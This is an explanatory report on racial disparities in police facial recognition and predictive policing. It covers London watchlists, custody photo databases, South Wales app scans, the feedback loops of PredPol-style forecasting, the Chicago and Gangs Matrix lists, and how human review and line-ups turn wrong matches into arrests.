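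### Who is on the watchlist

The Met's policy allows its watchlists to include people wanted by the courts, people subject to court orders, offenders under special supervision (such as sex offenders), and people who have committed serious crimes. Oswald, Jorgensen and colleagues put them at 10,000 to 17,000 names.

They also change little from place to place. The Metropolitan Police's *MPS LFR Deployments 2026* (2026), the force's official log, gives these figures for two days in January:

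| Site | Names on the watchlist | Faces seen (estimate) | Alerts | Arrests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ilford | 16,843 | 18,285 | 12 | 7 |
| Harrow | 16,834 | 15,810 | 11 | 4 |
| Harlesden | 16,846 | 5,940 | 2 | 1 |
| Hammersmith | 16,844 | 20,955 | 8 | 3 |

The watchlists for Ilford, in east London, and Harrow, in the north-west, differed in length by only nine names. Garbett found that nearly every list was longer than the one before, and suspects that the Met keeps adding people to a single base list. High Court judges who examined the Met's policy did not rule on the point, but they remarked that two very long lists of identical size were hard to explain as coincidence.

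A list of people suspected of robberies on one high street would tie the alerts there to local offending. Each group's share of a city-wide list depends on everyone London's police and courts are looking for, whatever the reason. Theft was the most common reason for arrest at the Met's cameras, according to Garbett's reading of the force's annual report, followed by breaches of court orders and similar conditions. Police usually learn of thefts from victims. They discover breaches largely by checking on people already under an order, so arrests for them depend more on past police attention.

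Police also identify few of the people on long lists. Oswald and colleagues cite evidence from the Equality and Human Rights Commission, Britain's equality regulator, that correct identifications averaged 0.06% of the names on the list, or about ten people for a list of 17,000. In the laboratory's estimates for Corsight, a list ten times as long gave ten times as many false alerts. The judges observed that listing people with no link to an area does not increase the intrusion on innocent passers-by, but that is true only of the number of scans.

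The make-up of the list affects who those false alerts fall on. Suppose the software is equally likely to confuse any two people from the same group and never confuses people from different groups. With 9,000 names from A and 1,000 from B on the list, each passer-by from A has nine times as many possible lookalikes as one from B. If over-policing changes the list to 7,000 names from A and 3,000 from B, B's false alert rate triples but is still less than half of A's. Over-policing therefore increases B's risk, but a small group is partly protected by having fewer people on the list.

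Sites and lists both help in interpreting the best-known figure on London alerts. The BBC's *'No arrests from false facial recognition alerts'* reports that eight of the ten people the system wrongly flagged between September 2024 and September 2025 were Black. The Met called the sample very small and the imbalance not statistically significant. Even with only ten cases, the result is hard to attribute to chance. If 13.5% of the people scanned were Black, as in London's population, eight or more out of ten would happen about four times in a million. If the figure were 40%, as in Thornton Heath, it would happen about 1% of the time. Chance is a reasonable explanation only if about half of the people scanned were Black.

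The choice of sites alone is therefore unlikely to explain the imbalance. For the make-up of the list to explain it, most of the people on the list would probably have to be Black. A more likely cause is that the software scores racial groups unevenly. This fits the laboratory's test of the same vendor's software, in which none of the seven people wrongly matched at the recommended threshold was white. The sites and the list may still have contributed.

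Researchers could settle the question if they knew the ethnic make-up of the watchlists. Oswald and colleagues point out that deleting each list after use prevents any independent check on how officers compiled it. Age is one of the few characteristics for which a figure exists. Garbett cites reporting by Liberty Investigates, a journalism unit, that the Met's lists contained an average of 105 people under 18.

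### Custody photographs

Many watchlist pictures, like most of those in the national database, come from police custody. The Centre for Crime and Justice Studies' *Facial recognition software, more accurate, but fair?* notes that forces may use images of people with no previous convictions. The database therefore reflects past arrests, including mistaken ones.

Police inspectors reported in November 2026 that forces had kept custody images they should have deleted, according to Bot Mutiny. Big Brother Watch, a civil liberties group that campaigns against police facial recognition, says every phone scan in South Wales searches thousands of unlawfully held pictures.

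Arrest figures give an idea of how uneven the collection is. In the data that the National Physical Laboratory used, about 10% of the Asian, Black and white people arrested in England and Wales were Black, compared with 4% of the general population. If the database has the same balance, it holds more than twice as many photographs of Black people as their share of the population would predict. Someone arrested three times may appear in the database three times. The laboratory's test database, for example, held roughly 180,000 custody pictures of about 116,000 people.

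An innocent person can be falsely matched only if their photograph is in the database. The database also affects which guilty people are identified. Suppose the same CCTV camera records two burglars on different nights. Police have a photograph of only one of them, because they once arrested him for carrying cannabis and released him without charge. A perfect algorithm will identify him and miss the other man, who has never been arrested. If police search young Black men for cannabis more often than young white men, perfect software will help them solve a larger share of the burglaries committed by Black men than of those committed by white men.

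Over-policing can also increase false matches in retrospective searches in two ways: police run more searches for suspects from the over-policed group, and they hold more photographs of its members. The number of false matches in the group is roughly proportional to the number of searches multiplied by the number of photographs. If extra police attention doubles both, false matches quadruple, even though the software is no worse at telling any two people apart.

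### Does the choice of searches matter more than the algorithm?

The laboratory tried to separate the two sources of inequality in its test of the Cognitec software, which police used for national searches. It looked at whose photograph the software ranked first when searching for volunteers who were not in the database, so the top result was always the wrong person. It then reweighted the results as if the probe images had the same demographic make-up as the census, and again as if they had the same make-up as police arrests. It concluded that the make-up of the probe images "can have a larger effect on equitability than algorithmic bias".

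Adding men and women together, the laboratory's results are as follows, in per cent. Rows may not add up to 100 because of rounding.

| Make-up of the probe images | Threshold | Searches that return somebody | Asian share of false candidates | Black share | White share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal groups | None | 100 | 36 | 35 | 30 |
| Census | None | 100 | 23 | 10 | 66 |
| Arrests | None | 100 | 23 | 14 | 63 |
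| Equal groups | 0.7 | 34 | 39 | 49 | 12 |
| Census | 0.7 | 15 | 32 | 20 | 49 |
| Arrests | 0.7 | 13 | 31 | 25 | 43 |

For Black people, the table shows the opposite of what the laboratory remarked. Their share of false candidates rises from 10% to 14% when the weights come from arrests instead of the census, and from 10% to 20% when the laboratory keeps the census weights and adds a threshold of 0.7. The threshold raises their share because it removes low-scoring candidates, and Cognitec's software gave high scores to strangers more often when they were Black or Asian.

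The remark does hold for sex. Without a threshold, men's share of false candidates rises from 47% under the census weights to 76% under the arrest weights, because most people police arrest are men. Adding the threshold under the census weights lowers men's share only from 47% to 36%. The remark also holds for the step from equal groups to the census, but no police force searches for equal numbers of each group. The comparison between the census and arrest weights is the relevant one for over-policing, and there the algorithm had the larger effect on Black people's share.

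A group's share of the errors can rise even as fewer of its members are affected. In 1,000 searches with the census weights, the software would wrongly return about 100 Black people without a threshold and about 30 with one, compared with about 660 and 74 white people. The threshold would reduce wrongful returns for both groups, but by more for white people.

The combined figure for Black people also doesn't show a shift between the sexes. With the threshold, changing from census to arrest weights raises the number of Black false candidates only slightly, from about 30 to about 33 per 1,000 searches. But the number of Black men rises from about 8 to 21, and the number of Black women falls from about 23 to 12. Arrests include far more Black men than Black women, while the software was much more likely to confuse Black women. These two inequalities partly cancel out in the total, and the police's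 choices harm Black men more.

Unlike the national database, the test database was balanced, with about 60,000 photographs from each of the three ethnic groups. If Black people make up about 10% of the national database instead of a third, their share of false candidates will be lower than in the table, because each search has relatively fewer Black faces to return by mistake. The number of errors could still be much higher, because 10% of the national database's 16.5 million photographs is about 27 times the number of photographs of Black people in the test. Arrests are also only a stand-in for who appears in probe images. Police search for people recorded on camera, and the mix of suspects in CCTV footage from shops may differ from the mix of people they arrest.

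### Whom officers choose to scan

Officer-initiated scans depend on an officer's judgement about one person rather than on the choice of street. Wilding and Dathan (2026) report in *Police expand use of facial recognition apps* that officers typically scan someone who refuses to give a name or whom they suspect of giving a false one. Merseyside Police says that its officers may scan only after exhausting other reasonable ways of identifying the person. An officer still has to decide whom to approach and whether to believe the answer.

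The best figures come from South Wales, where police scanned 257 adults and 14 children, two of them under ten, in 2025. People from ethnic minorities were 24% of those scanned, 11% of those arrested in the force's area and about 7% of its residents. Big Brother Watch obtained the figures through a freedom of information request, the Guardian published them in November 2026, and Bot Mutiny's *South Wales Police Face Scans Selected Ethnic Minority People at 24%* (2026) summarises them.

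A person from an ethnic minority was about four times as likely as a white person to be scanned, relative to population, and about two and a half times as likely relative to arrests. The number of people scanned was small but large enough to rule out chance. About 65 of them were from ethnic minorities, compared with about 30 expected from the arrest figures.

These comparison populations may be wrong, however. About a fifth of Cardiff's residents are from ethnic minorities, so if officers used the app mainly there, the 7% figure for the whole force area is too low a baseline. Arrests in Cardiff would also be more ethnically mixed than arrests across the force area. People whom officers cannot identify may differ from people they arrest, since visitors and recent migrants are less likely to carry a British driving licence. A breakdown of scans by place and reason would show how much of the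 gap these factors explain.

More than half of the scans were of people suspected of a crime, unlawfully at large or in breach of bail. About one in ten was of a suspected missing person, and officers used the app to identify a dead person about once a fortnight. When the app found a match, officers made an arrest in 48% of cases and took no further action in a third. South Wales Police accepted that the figures raised concerns about disproportionality, said that its use of the app was at an early stage and promised to review its approach.

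These numbers are far smaller than the millions of faces that live cameras scan, but each of these scans involves an encounter with an officer. The numbers are likely to grow. In November 2026 the Met gave the app to 100 officers for its pilot, according to Big Brother Watch (2026), and Merseyside has put it on 125 officers' phones. Wilding and Dathan report that Thames Valley and West Yorkshire have explored adopting it, and that West Midlands Police has begun running searches on images from officers' body-worn cameras.

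In the United States, immigration agents use a similar app, Mobile Fortify, on a larger scale. It lets an agent photograph someone with a phone and search several government databases. *Black Migrants Bear Brunt of ICE's Facial Recognition Push* (Gurmu, Opoti and Mohamed, 2026) describes its use in Minnesota in early 2026, when the federal government sent thousands of agents to Minneapolis, St Paul and the rest of the state. The city of Minneapolis estimated that the campaign led to 4,000 arrests.

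Agents do not know a stranger's immigration status before they scan, so they also collect information about citizens. They therefore have to choose whom to scan on other grounds, such as a person's location, speech or appearance. Gurmu and colleagues argue that agents chose people by race and went to places that they assumed immigrants used. Their article is written to persuade and draws on a submission to the United Nations by the Black Alliance for Just Immigration, an advocacy group. A count of scans by ethnicity, like the one from South Wales, would test their claim.

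### Arrests in American cities

If these mechanisms matter in practice, places that use facial recognition should have more unequal arrests than similar places that do not. Johnson, Johnson and colleagues (2022) looked for this pattern in *Facial recognition systems in policing and racial disparities in arrests*, using 2016 data from 1,136 American cities. Cities whose police used the technology had higher arrest rates for Black people and lower ones for white people than comparable cities without it. The difference came mainly from arrests of adults.

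To make the cities comparable, Johnson and colleagues used a "doubly robust" method. They estimated how likely each city's police were to adopt facial recognition, given the city's characteristics, and used those estimates to weight the cities so that adopters and non-adopters were similar. They also modeled arrest rates directly from the same characteristics. The result is sound if either the adoption model or the arrest model is right, provided that the researchers measured everything important that affects both adoption and arrests.

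That condition is hard to meet, because a police department that buys new surveillance tools may also patrol more aggressively, which census data would not capture. The lower arrest rate for white people is another reason for caution, since a tool that helps identify suspects should, if anything, lead to more arrests in every group. Police might have shifted their effort from white suspects to Black ones after adopting the tool, or the two sets of cities might have differed all along. Data from a single year cannot show which explanation is right. Following the same cities before and after adoption would be a better test.

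The study also cannot separate the effects of police choices from those of software errors, which were more common in 2016 than they are now. Two of the researchers argued in *Police Facial Recognition Technology Can’t Tell Black People Apart*, published in Scientific American, that even error-free software would probably add to unequal enforcement, because police concentrate on Black neighbourhoods and Black people are overrepresented in police photograph databases. They added that officers tend to follow a computer's advice when it fits a stereotype. All three explanations are plausible, but citywide totals cannot show which one is responsible. Researchers would need arrest records that state whether a facial recognition search led officers to the suspect.

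## Can predictive policing steer more surveillance towards the same places and people?

Police use their own records to help decide where to put cameras and whom to look for, and the resulting arrests add to those records. Researchers have studied this feedback loop most closely in predictive policing, which uses police data to forecast where crime will occur or who will be involved. Forecasts can send officers back to the same places even when crime is no higher there than elsewhere. The effect is strong when the records come from crimes officers find on patrol, and much weaker when they come from victims' reports.

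### Forecasting places

PredPol, the best-known forecasting program, borrows its mathematics from the study of earthquakes. One shock makes others nearby more likely for a while, and burglaries seem to cluster in the same way. The program divides a city into boxes 500 feet (about 150 metres) across and estimates each box's crime rate every day:

forecast = μ + the sum, over past crimes in the box, of θ × ω × e^(−ω × days since the crime)

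Here μ is the box's background rate, θ is the average number of further crimes that each crime sets off, and ω is how fast the effect fades. With invented values of 0.05 crimes a day for μ, 0.3 for θ and 0.1 for ω, a burglary raises that day's forecast from 0.05 to 0.08. The increase halves about every week and is almost gone after a month. Officers get a map of the boxes with the highest forecasts.

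PredPol's makers stressed that its formula uses no information about race. It does use police records, so a box where officers record most of the crime will get a higher forecast than an identical box where they record little of it.

PredPol renamed itself Geolitica in 2021 and closed at the end of 2023. Los Angeles, its most prominent customer, had dropped the software in 2020. The Markup's *Predictive Policing Software Terrible At Predicting Crimes* (2023) examined 23,631 forecasts for Plainfield, New Jersey, and found that fewer than 100 matched a reported crime of the right type. A low figure was almost inevitable, because the software made about 80 forecasts a day in a town that never recorded more than 22 crimes in a single day. A comparison with human analysts would have been fairer.

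Plainfield's officers said they had never used the forecasts to direct patrols. None of the 37 other departments that The Markup asked could name an arrest that resulted directly from a forecast. Forecasts that officers ignore cannot start a feedback loop, so the simulations described below show what happens when officers follow the software faithfully.

### Lists of people

Chicago's police began scoring individuals in 2012. Their Strategic Subject List estimated how likely a person was to shoot somebody, or be shot, within 18 months. Late in 2013 a police commander visited Robert McDaniel, a 22-year-old Black man with no violent record, to warn him against committing crimes. McDaniel was one of about 400 people on an early version of the list, known as the "heat list".

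The list grew because the department scored everyone it had arrested in the previous four years. According to the Chicago Office of Inspector General's *Advisory Concerning the Chicago Police Department's Predictive Risk Models* (2020), 399,412 people had scores by July 2018. A person arrested once for a minor non-violent offence could get a score, while a gunshot victim with no arrests could not. The calculation used arrests for violence, weapons and, in one version, drugs, whether or not the person was convicted.

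Some people with high scores also received an official warning visit, after which prosecutors could bring harsher charges if police arrested them again. Officers began citing scores in arrest reports in 2015. The Chicago Office of Inspector General found that the department had not updated the scores between August 2016 and January 2019, and that one district commander believed about 95% of the people on the list were gang members or associates. According to the department's own data, 16% were confirmed gang members.

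Saunders, Hunt and Hollywood evaluated the first version of Chicago's list for the RAND Corporation in 2016. They found that people on the list were no less likely to be shot than similar people who were not on it, but were more likely to be arrested for a shooting. Officers may have treated the list as a source of suspects. Chicago ended the programme on 1 November 2019.

London's equivalent was the Gangs Matrix, which the Met set up after the 2011 riots. Officers used intelligence from more than one source to identify people they believed were gang members, then graded each one red, amber or green based on evidence of violence and intelligence about weapons and gang disputes. At its peak in August 2017, the Matrix listed 3,881 people. The Sigrid Rausing Trust's *Victory for human rights organisations as UK Met Police agree to overhaul* reports that nearly 80% of people on the Matrix were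 Black. By comparison, 27% of people convicted of serious youth violence offences were Black, according to SMK's *Best Use of Law*, a page celebrating the campaign against the Matrix.

YJLC's *ICO finds Gangs Matrix breached Data Protection Laws* reports that the data protection regulator found multiple serious breaches of the law in 2018. The civil liberties group Liberty then took the Met to court. According to Liberty's *Met to overhaul 'racist' Gangs Matrix after landmark legal challenge* (2022), the force admitted that it had operated the Matrix unlawfully. The Met abolished the Matrix on 13 February 2024.

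The Metropolitan Police defended the Matrix with an analysis of 7,000 people, whose convictions, cautions and warnings rose before officers added them to it and fell sharply afterwards. This is weak evidence that the Matrix worked, because officers add people when their offending looks worst, so some decline would follow anyway. People also offend less in prison and as they get older.

The Violence Harm Assessment, which replaced the Gangs Matrix, scores recorded offences by the harm they cause and, unlike the Matrix, does not depend on suspected gang membership. In March 2024 the Metropolitan Police listed 1,413 people under it, of whom 942 (67%) were Black and 413 were under 18. Membership changes quickly, with 770 people joining and 710 leaving between March and July 2026 (Metropolitan Police, *Violence Harm Assessment figures*, 2026). Ffrench and Whitfield, who campaigned against the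 Matrix, say the new list is more systematic and time-limited, but still call it racially discriminatory and say the Met can't explain the imbalance. Some of the imbalance may reflect real differences in serious violence.

People who work on policing and race seem to object more to forecasts about individuals than to forecasts about places. In *Negotiating Risk Boundaries in AI for Policing Through Mixed-Stakeholder Deliberation*, Jorgensen, Reilly and colleagues (2026) asked 30 police officers, community representatives and academics to rate 13 uses of AI. Every group that assessed hotspot mapping rated it medium risk, suitable for use with rigorous checks, while every group that assessed individual profiling rated it unacceptable. Most participants came through the networks of a police programme on race, so they do not represent the public.

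### How the loop works

*Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) studies the feedback mathematically, using a model city with two districts and one officer. Each recorded crime is a ball in an urn, red for district A and black for district B. Every day the department draws a ball at random, sends the officer to the matching district and puts the ball back. If the officer finds a crime, the department adds another ball of that colour. Nobody records crimes in the other district that day.

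Suppose that crime is equally common in both districts and that the urn starts with three red balls and two black ones. The officer has a 60% chance of going to A. If the officer finds crime there, the urn then holds four red balls and two black ones, and the chance of going to A rises to 67%. If the officer next finds crime in A, B, A and A, the urn holds seven red balls and three black ones, and the chance is 70%. The records now show more than twice as much crime in A, and later patrols will seem to confirm this because the officer spends more days there.

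The share of red balls eventually settles at a value determined by chance. The possible values follow a bell-like curve called a beta distribution, whose shape depends only on the starting balls. With three red and two black balls at the start, the share settles at 60% on average and has only about a 15% chance of settling between 45% and 55%. With 300 red and 200 black, it will almost certainly settle between 55% and 65%. A long, unequal history therefore stays in the forecasts almost unchanged, however many years of patrols follow.

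On average, this version of the loop preserves an inequality without enlarging it. The inequality grows if the department sends every patrol to the district with more records, which is closer to what happens when software marks only the highest-ranked boxes on a map. The table shows district A's share of all records, in per cent, when both districts have equal crime and A starts with 60 records to B's 40. The department sends out 100 patrols a round, and one patrol in ten finds a crime. The figures are averages, so they leave out chance variation.

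| Rounds completed | Patrols in proportion to records | All patrols to the district with more records | Patrols in proportion to records, with Ensign's correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60.0 | 60.0 | 60.0 |
| 1 | 60.0 | 63.6 | 59.5 |
| 2 | 60.0 | 66.7 | 59.1 |
| 3 | 60.0 | 69.2 | 58.7 |
| 10 | 60.0 | 80.0 | 56.7 |
| 100 | 60.0 | 96.4 | 51.7 |

A small real difference in crime between two areas also skews the records, even if police allocate patrols in proportion to recorded crime. Ensign and colleagues proved that if an officer finds crime on 10% of visits to A and 11% of visits to B, B's share of the records eventually approaches 100%, although B has only 52% of the crime. Each extra crime found in B leads to more visits there, and officers then find more crime.

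This can take a very long time. If A and B each started with 100 records, B would have about 61% of the records by the time A's had grown a hundredfold. Discarding old records, as PredPol does, speeds up the drift because a smaller set of records tips more easily towards one area. Ensign and colleagues simulated this using estimates for the two Oakland districts with the most drug records, removing 1% of the records each day. Within 1,000 days, the simulated department was sending all its officers to the busier district, which had an estimated 56.7% of the pair's drug crime.

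Crimes that victims report slow the process, because they enter the records regardless of where officers patrol. With equal weight on reported and discovered crimes, the formula for the long-run share gives B about 54% in the 10% and 11% example. The error is small compared with using discovered crime alone, which gives B 100%. The formula assumes that victims in both districts report crimes in proportion to the true level of crime.

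### Correcting the records

The correction discards some of the crimes that officers find, and discards more of them where officers go more often. If 60% of patrols go to A, the department drops 60% of the crimes its officers find in A and 40% of those they find in B. With *p* as the share of patrols sent to A, the new records are then proportional to:

- in A: crime rate in A × p × (1 − p)
- in B: crime rate in B × (1 − p) × p

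The patrol terms are the same in both lines, so the records grow in proportion to crime. In the table's first round, patrols find six crimes in A and four in B. The department keeps 40% of the six and 60% of the four, which is 2.4 in each district. A's old lead of 20 records remains but matters less as new records accumulate. Reported crimes need no discount, so the department counts them in full.

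Ensign and colleagues also applied the correction to PredPol's own algorithm by filtering the data before the algorithm used it. In their simulation, the forecasts swung widely without the filter and did not settle at the right share, while with it they varied around the right share but were still noisy.

A department would need three things for this to work in practice. It must send at least some patrols everywhere, because if every patrol goes to A, the rule discards everything they find. It must also know where its officers have been, and only two of the 38 departments that The Markup approached supplied such data. Finally, officers must find crime equally easily in both districts. If they search people on weaker grounds in one district, they will find more drugs per patrol there, and the correction will count this as more crime.

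### Oakland, Los Angeles and Baltimore

*To predict and serve?* (2016), the study that made feedback loops a public issue, used drug offences, which police mostly discover for themselves. Kristian Lum and William Isaac ran PredPol's published algorithm on police drug records from Oakland, California. They compared the results with an estimate of where drug users lived, based on a national health survey and a synthetic population matching the city's. Estimated drug use was fairly even across the city, but two largely non-white, low-income areas had about 200 times as many drug arrests as elsewhere. The algorithm would have targeted Black people at about twice the rate of white people.

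The unequal records alone produced that result, without a feedback loop. Lum and Isaac tested the loop separately by adding 20% to the crimes observed wherever the algorithm sent police. The forecasts for those places then rose further and further above those for other places.

Some of their assumptions are open to challenge. The estimate places drug crime where users live, although people also buy and use drugs elsewhere. The Human Rights Data Analysis Group replies in its *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias* that about 65% of the incidents were for possession, which is more likely than dealing to happen near home, and that the feedback result does not depend on the estimate. The result does depend on the 20% figure, which Lum and Isaac chose for illustration. Their study also contained no forecasts that a police force had received. The Markup (2021) examined real PredPol forecasts for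 38 cities and found that the software disproportionately targeted low-income, Black and Latino neighbourhoods, although it could not establish how far officers followed the forecasts.

The only randomised evidence among these studies comes from Los Angeles. Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler (2018), in *Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?*, used data from a trial in three police divisions between November 2011 and January 2013. Each day officers received a map with 20 boxes. A random draw decided whether the software or a human analyst had chosen the boxes, and officers didn't know which. The ethnic make-up of the people arrested did not differ significantly between software days and analyst days.

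Arrests inside the boxes roughly doubled on days when the software chose them instead of analysts, while total arrests in each division stayed level or fell slightly. The software therefore changed where officers made arrests, if not whom they arrested. Crime was also higher in the software's boxes, and arrests per 100 crimes were about the same as in the analysts' boxes in two divisions and lower in the third (8.5 against 14.9).

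Brantingham and Mohler helped to found PredPol, but the limits on what the trial could measure matter more. Officers patrolled hotspots on both the software days and the analyst days, so the trial could not show whether hotspot patrols themselves affect some groups more than others. It did not count stops and searches that ended without an arrest. The software used data on burglaries, car thefts and thefts from cars, which victims usually report, so arrests never fed back into the forecasts. Brantingham and colleagues warn that pessimism may be justified if police switch to data on arrests or on offences that officers find at their own discretion.

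The newest of these studies, *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* (Semsar, Waters and colleagues, 2026), found that the bias could go in the opposite direction. It simulated 300 days of patrols in Baltimore using the city's crime records, and compared PredPol with two simpler hotspot methods. It assumed that one officer in a neighbourhood detects half of its crimes, two detect three quarters, and so on. In some runs victims reported 40% of crimes, and in others only police detections counted.

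PredPol's patrols shifted over time towards Black neighbourhoods when the simulation used records of aggravated assault. With records of all crimes, they shifted in most runs towards White neighbourhoods, including Mount Vernon and Canton. Black neighbourhoods still received more police on average in most runs. In most settings, PredPol distributed police more fairly and detected more crime than the hotspot methods, but inequality between neighbourhoods grew faster with PredPol. Replacing forecasting software with ordinary hotspot maps would therefore not remove the problem.

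The Baltimore result does not refute the Oakland one, because the two studies used different measures of crime. Lum and Isaac checked police records against a health survey. Semsar and colleagues treated police records as a complete list of crimes and called a neighbourhood over-policed if its share of officers exceeded its share of those crimes. If police had already recorded too much crime in Black areas or too little in White ones, this method would not detect it. The choice of offence also matters, because drug arrests follow patrols more closely than recorded thefts do.

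Victims' reports are a better basis for forecasts than arrests, but they are also biased. Semsar and colleagues describe a simulation of Bogotá in which forecasts based on victims' reports overlooked districts where people seldom reported crime. In the United States, according to official figures quoted by The Markup, victims report fewer than half of violent and property crimes, and Black, Latino and poorer victims are more likely than others to report them. Partly for this reason, forecasts based on reported crime may still concentrate patrols in their neighbourhoods.

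### From forecasts to cameras

Police have already connected forecasts about people to other kinds of surveillance. Chicago's police department intended its risk scores to inform the local centres where it monitored crime in real time, according to *predictive policing* on the personal website redshiftzero. In September 2026, Techdirt's *predictive policing* page relayed a 404 Media investigation into US Border Patrol units that analyse bank records and other data. They pass the results to local police, who pull over drivers not suspected of any specific crime.

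Live facial recognition could create a feedback loop that keeps directing surveillance to the same places only if four things happened. Recorded crime would have to influence where police send the cameras, the cameras would have to lead to arrests, the arrests would have to add to the area's crime records, and those records would have to lead police to send the cameras there again.

Published evidence supports the first two links in London, where most of the Met's deployments rely on its hotspot rule and the cameras lead to arrests. The published rule includes no mention of officers using a program like PredPol to choose sites.

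The third link is doubtful. Camera arrests may not count towards an area's crime rate, as Met officers told Garbett, and even if they do, the effect is probably weak. If the cameras find a man wanted for a robbery in another borough last year, police have already recorded the robbery there. The deployment adds a new crime to the local figures only if officers discover another offence, such as drug possession. The fourth link, that those extra records bring the cameras back, is an inference that nobody appears to have tested.

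Hotspot patrols may also increase officer-initiated scans, because officers with the app will meet more people in the places their force sends them, but that too is an inference.

A feedback loop seems more plausible for people than for places, because arrests supply the photographs that police search. It is unknown how many new faces facial recognition itself adds to the database. Live cameras mostly find people whose photographs police already have, so the resulting arrests will often add a second picture of the same person. Retrospective searches also return people already in the database, but arrests made without facial recognition can add someone new.

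In an invented example of this loop, groups A and B each contain 1,000 people who commit one offence a year on camera. Police hold photographs of 200 people from A and 400 from B because they searched B more often in the past. They catch half of the offenders whose photographs they hold and a tenth of the others, and photograph everyone they arrest.

| Year | Photographs held, A | Photographs held, B | Arrests, A | Arrests, B |
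|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200 | 400 | 180 | 260 |
| 2 | 280 | 460 | 212 | 284 |
| 3 | 352 | 514 | 241 | 306 |

Members of B are 44% more likely than members of A to be arrested in the first year and 27% more likely in the third, for the same offending. The gap shrinks because police can add each person to the database only once, so A gradually catches up. Unlike the patrol loop, this one does not keep growing by itself, but old searches still affect arrests for years. If police keep searching B more often, they keep renewing the gap.

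## How does a wrong match become a stop or an arrest?

A wrong match leads to an arrest when the people who should catch the mistake accept it. The software only proposes a face. An operator, an investigator and often a witness then decide whether it belongs to the suspect. In most of the known cases, they accepted the match because the two faces looked alike, which is also why the software proposed that face. Officers often did not check other evidence, such as where the person was at the time of the crime.

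### From a poor picture to a suspect

Some errors begin with the probe image, the picture police submit for a search. *Garbage In, Garbage Out* (2019), by Clare Garvie of Georgetown University's law school, describes how New York detectives searched for a man who had stolen beer from a pharmacy. The store's camera image was blurred, and searching with it produced nothing useful. A detective thought the thief looked like the actor Woody Harrelson, so officers submitted a photograph of Harrelson instead, picked a man from the results and arrested him. Garvie also found that officers edited probe images, for example by pasting in another person's eyes or mouth, so the software looked for people who resembled the edited face.

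British police ran 291,341 retrospective searches in the year to March 2026, and 74% returned at least one possible match, according to CaraComp's *Facial recognition technology* (2026), a software vendor's summary of an official inspection. The Scottish Biometrics Commissioner (2025) reported that only about 2% of Scottish searches in 2023–24 ended in a positive match, and the rest gave police no lead. The two figures cover different years and forces, but the gap suggests that operators reject most of the software's possible matches.

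Even a very careful operator can pass on many wrong names, because most lists of possible matches don't include the culprit. Suppose that 740 of 1,000 searches return possible matches, but only 15 of those lists include the culprit, and the operator picks the culprit out every time. In the other 725 searches, the operator accepts a lookalike 1% of the time. Investigators then receive about 22 names, close to the Scottish rate. About seven of those names, or a third, belong to innocent people, even though the operator handled 99% of the searches correctly.

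Investigators may not know how weak a lead is, or even that it came from software. Yu and Wessler, of the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), describe the case of Kimberlee Williams, a grandmother in Oklahoma. In December 2019 and January 2020, someone impersonated bank customers in three Maryland counties and withdrew thousands of dollars. A bank investigator sent a picture of the suspect to a national mailing list for police and private investigators. Somebody on the list ran the picture through facial recognition software and replied with Williams's name and photograph.

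The bank investigator told police in one county that the name came from facial recognition, without saying who had run the search or how. Police in the other two counties learned only that someone had "recognized" the suspect as Williams, whom the first county was already investigating, so the match looked like another police force's work. Detectives compared the photographs, thought the two women looked similar and obtained warrants. They did not check whether Williams, who had never been to Maryland, could have been there.

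Security staff at a military base found the warrants during an identity check in June 2021 and detained her. She spent six months in jail and lost her job before prosecutors dropped the last charges. Yu and Wessler say that the Maryland police hid their reliance on the software from the court when they applied for an arrest warrant.

### How well people check a match

People are good at recognising friends in bad photographs, which may make them overconfident about strangers. In *Passport Officers' Errors in Face Matching* (2014), White, Kemp and colleagues asked Australian passport officers to compare photographs with people standing in front of them. The officers accepted 14% of the photographs that showed somebody else. They did no better than students, and experienced officers did no better than new ones.

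*Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software* (White, Dunn and colleagues, 2015) tested a task closer to police work. Participants saw a passport photograph beside the eight most similar faces that a search program had found, and had to decide whether any of the eight was the same person. They were wrong more than half the time with adult faces. Passport staff who used the program every day did no better than students, but specialist facial examiners were 20 percentage points more accurate. The photographs were of passport quality, so the task may be harder for a police operator working from a CCTV image.

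A computer's result can also sway the person who checks it. Fysh and Bindemann (2018) showed people pairs of faces, each with a label saying whether they were the same person. Most labels were correct, but people made more mistakes when a label was wrong. Howard, Rabbitt and Sirotin (2020) gave 376 volunteers a similar task, telling some that the labels came from a computer and others that they came from a human. Both kinds of label shifted their similarity ratings by a full step on the scale.

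The volunteers in Howard's experiment could tell similar pairs from dissimilar ones as well as people who saw no label, but they needed less resemblance to call a pair a match. Telling investigators to look carefully may therefore not be enough, because they can notice the differences and still discount them. Nobody faced arrest in these laboratory tests, and police operators may be more cautious. But an investigator who receives a face that an operator has already confirmed is in much the same position as the volunteers.

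People and software work well together when each judges separately. Phillips and colleagues (2018) combined forensic examiners' ratings with face recognition algorithms' scores, which the examiners had not seen. Combining one examiner with the best algorithm was more accurate than combining two examiners. In police searches, the operator usually sees only faces the software has already selected, so this result does not show that police review works equally well.

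The checker's own ethnicity also affects how well they compare faces. Meissner and Brigham (2001) pooled studies of nearly 5,000 people and found that participants were about one and a half times as likely to falsely recognise an unfamiliar face of another race as one of their own. Those studies tested memory, but Megreya, White and Burton (2011) found the same weakness when people compared faces side by side. Where most operators are white, human review is likely to be weakest for Black and Asian faces, which some software also confuses most often.

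### Why a witness adds little

Police often try to confirm a lead with a photo line-up, in which a witness looks for the culprit among photos of the suspect and several other people, known as fillers. A line-up works best when police suspect someone for a reason unrelated to appearance, such as a fingerprint or a phone record. An innocent person whose phone was near the crime would resemble the culprit only by chance, so a witness who picks out the suspect adds real evidence.

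Facial recognition removes that safeguard. It selects people because they resemble the culprit, so an innocent suspect will usually look more like the culprit than the fillers do. The effect on the strength of the evidence follows from a standard rule of probability:

odds of guilt after = odds of guilt before × (chance of being picked if guilty ÷ chance of being picked if innocent)

In the invented example, two-thirds of the names that reached investigators were right, or odds of two to one. Suppose a witness picks a guilty suspect 60% of the time and an innocent suspect with no special resemblance to the culprit 10% of the time. A pick then multiplies the odds of guilt by six, to 12 to one, or a 92% chance. If innocent suspects are instead close lookalikes whom the witness would pick 40% of the time, a pick multiplies the odds by only 1.5, to three to one, or a 75% chance. A detective who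 treats the second pick like the first will expect to be wrong about 8% of the time but will be wrong 25% of the time.

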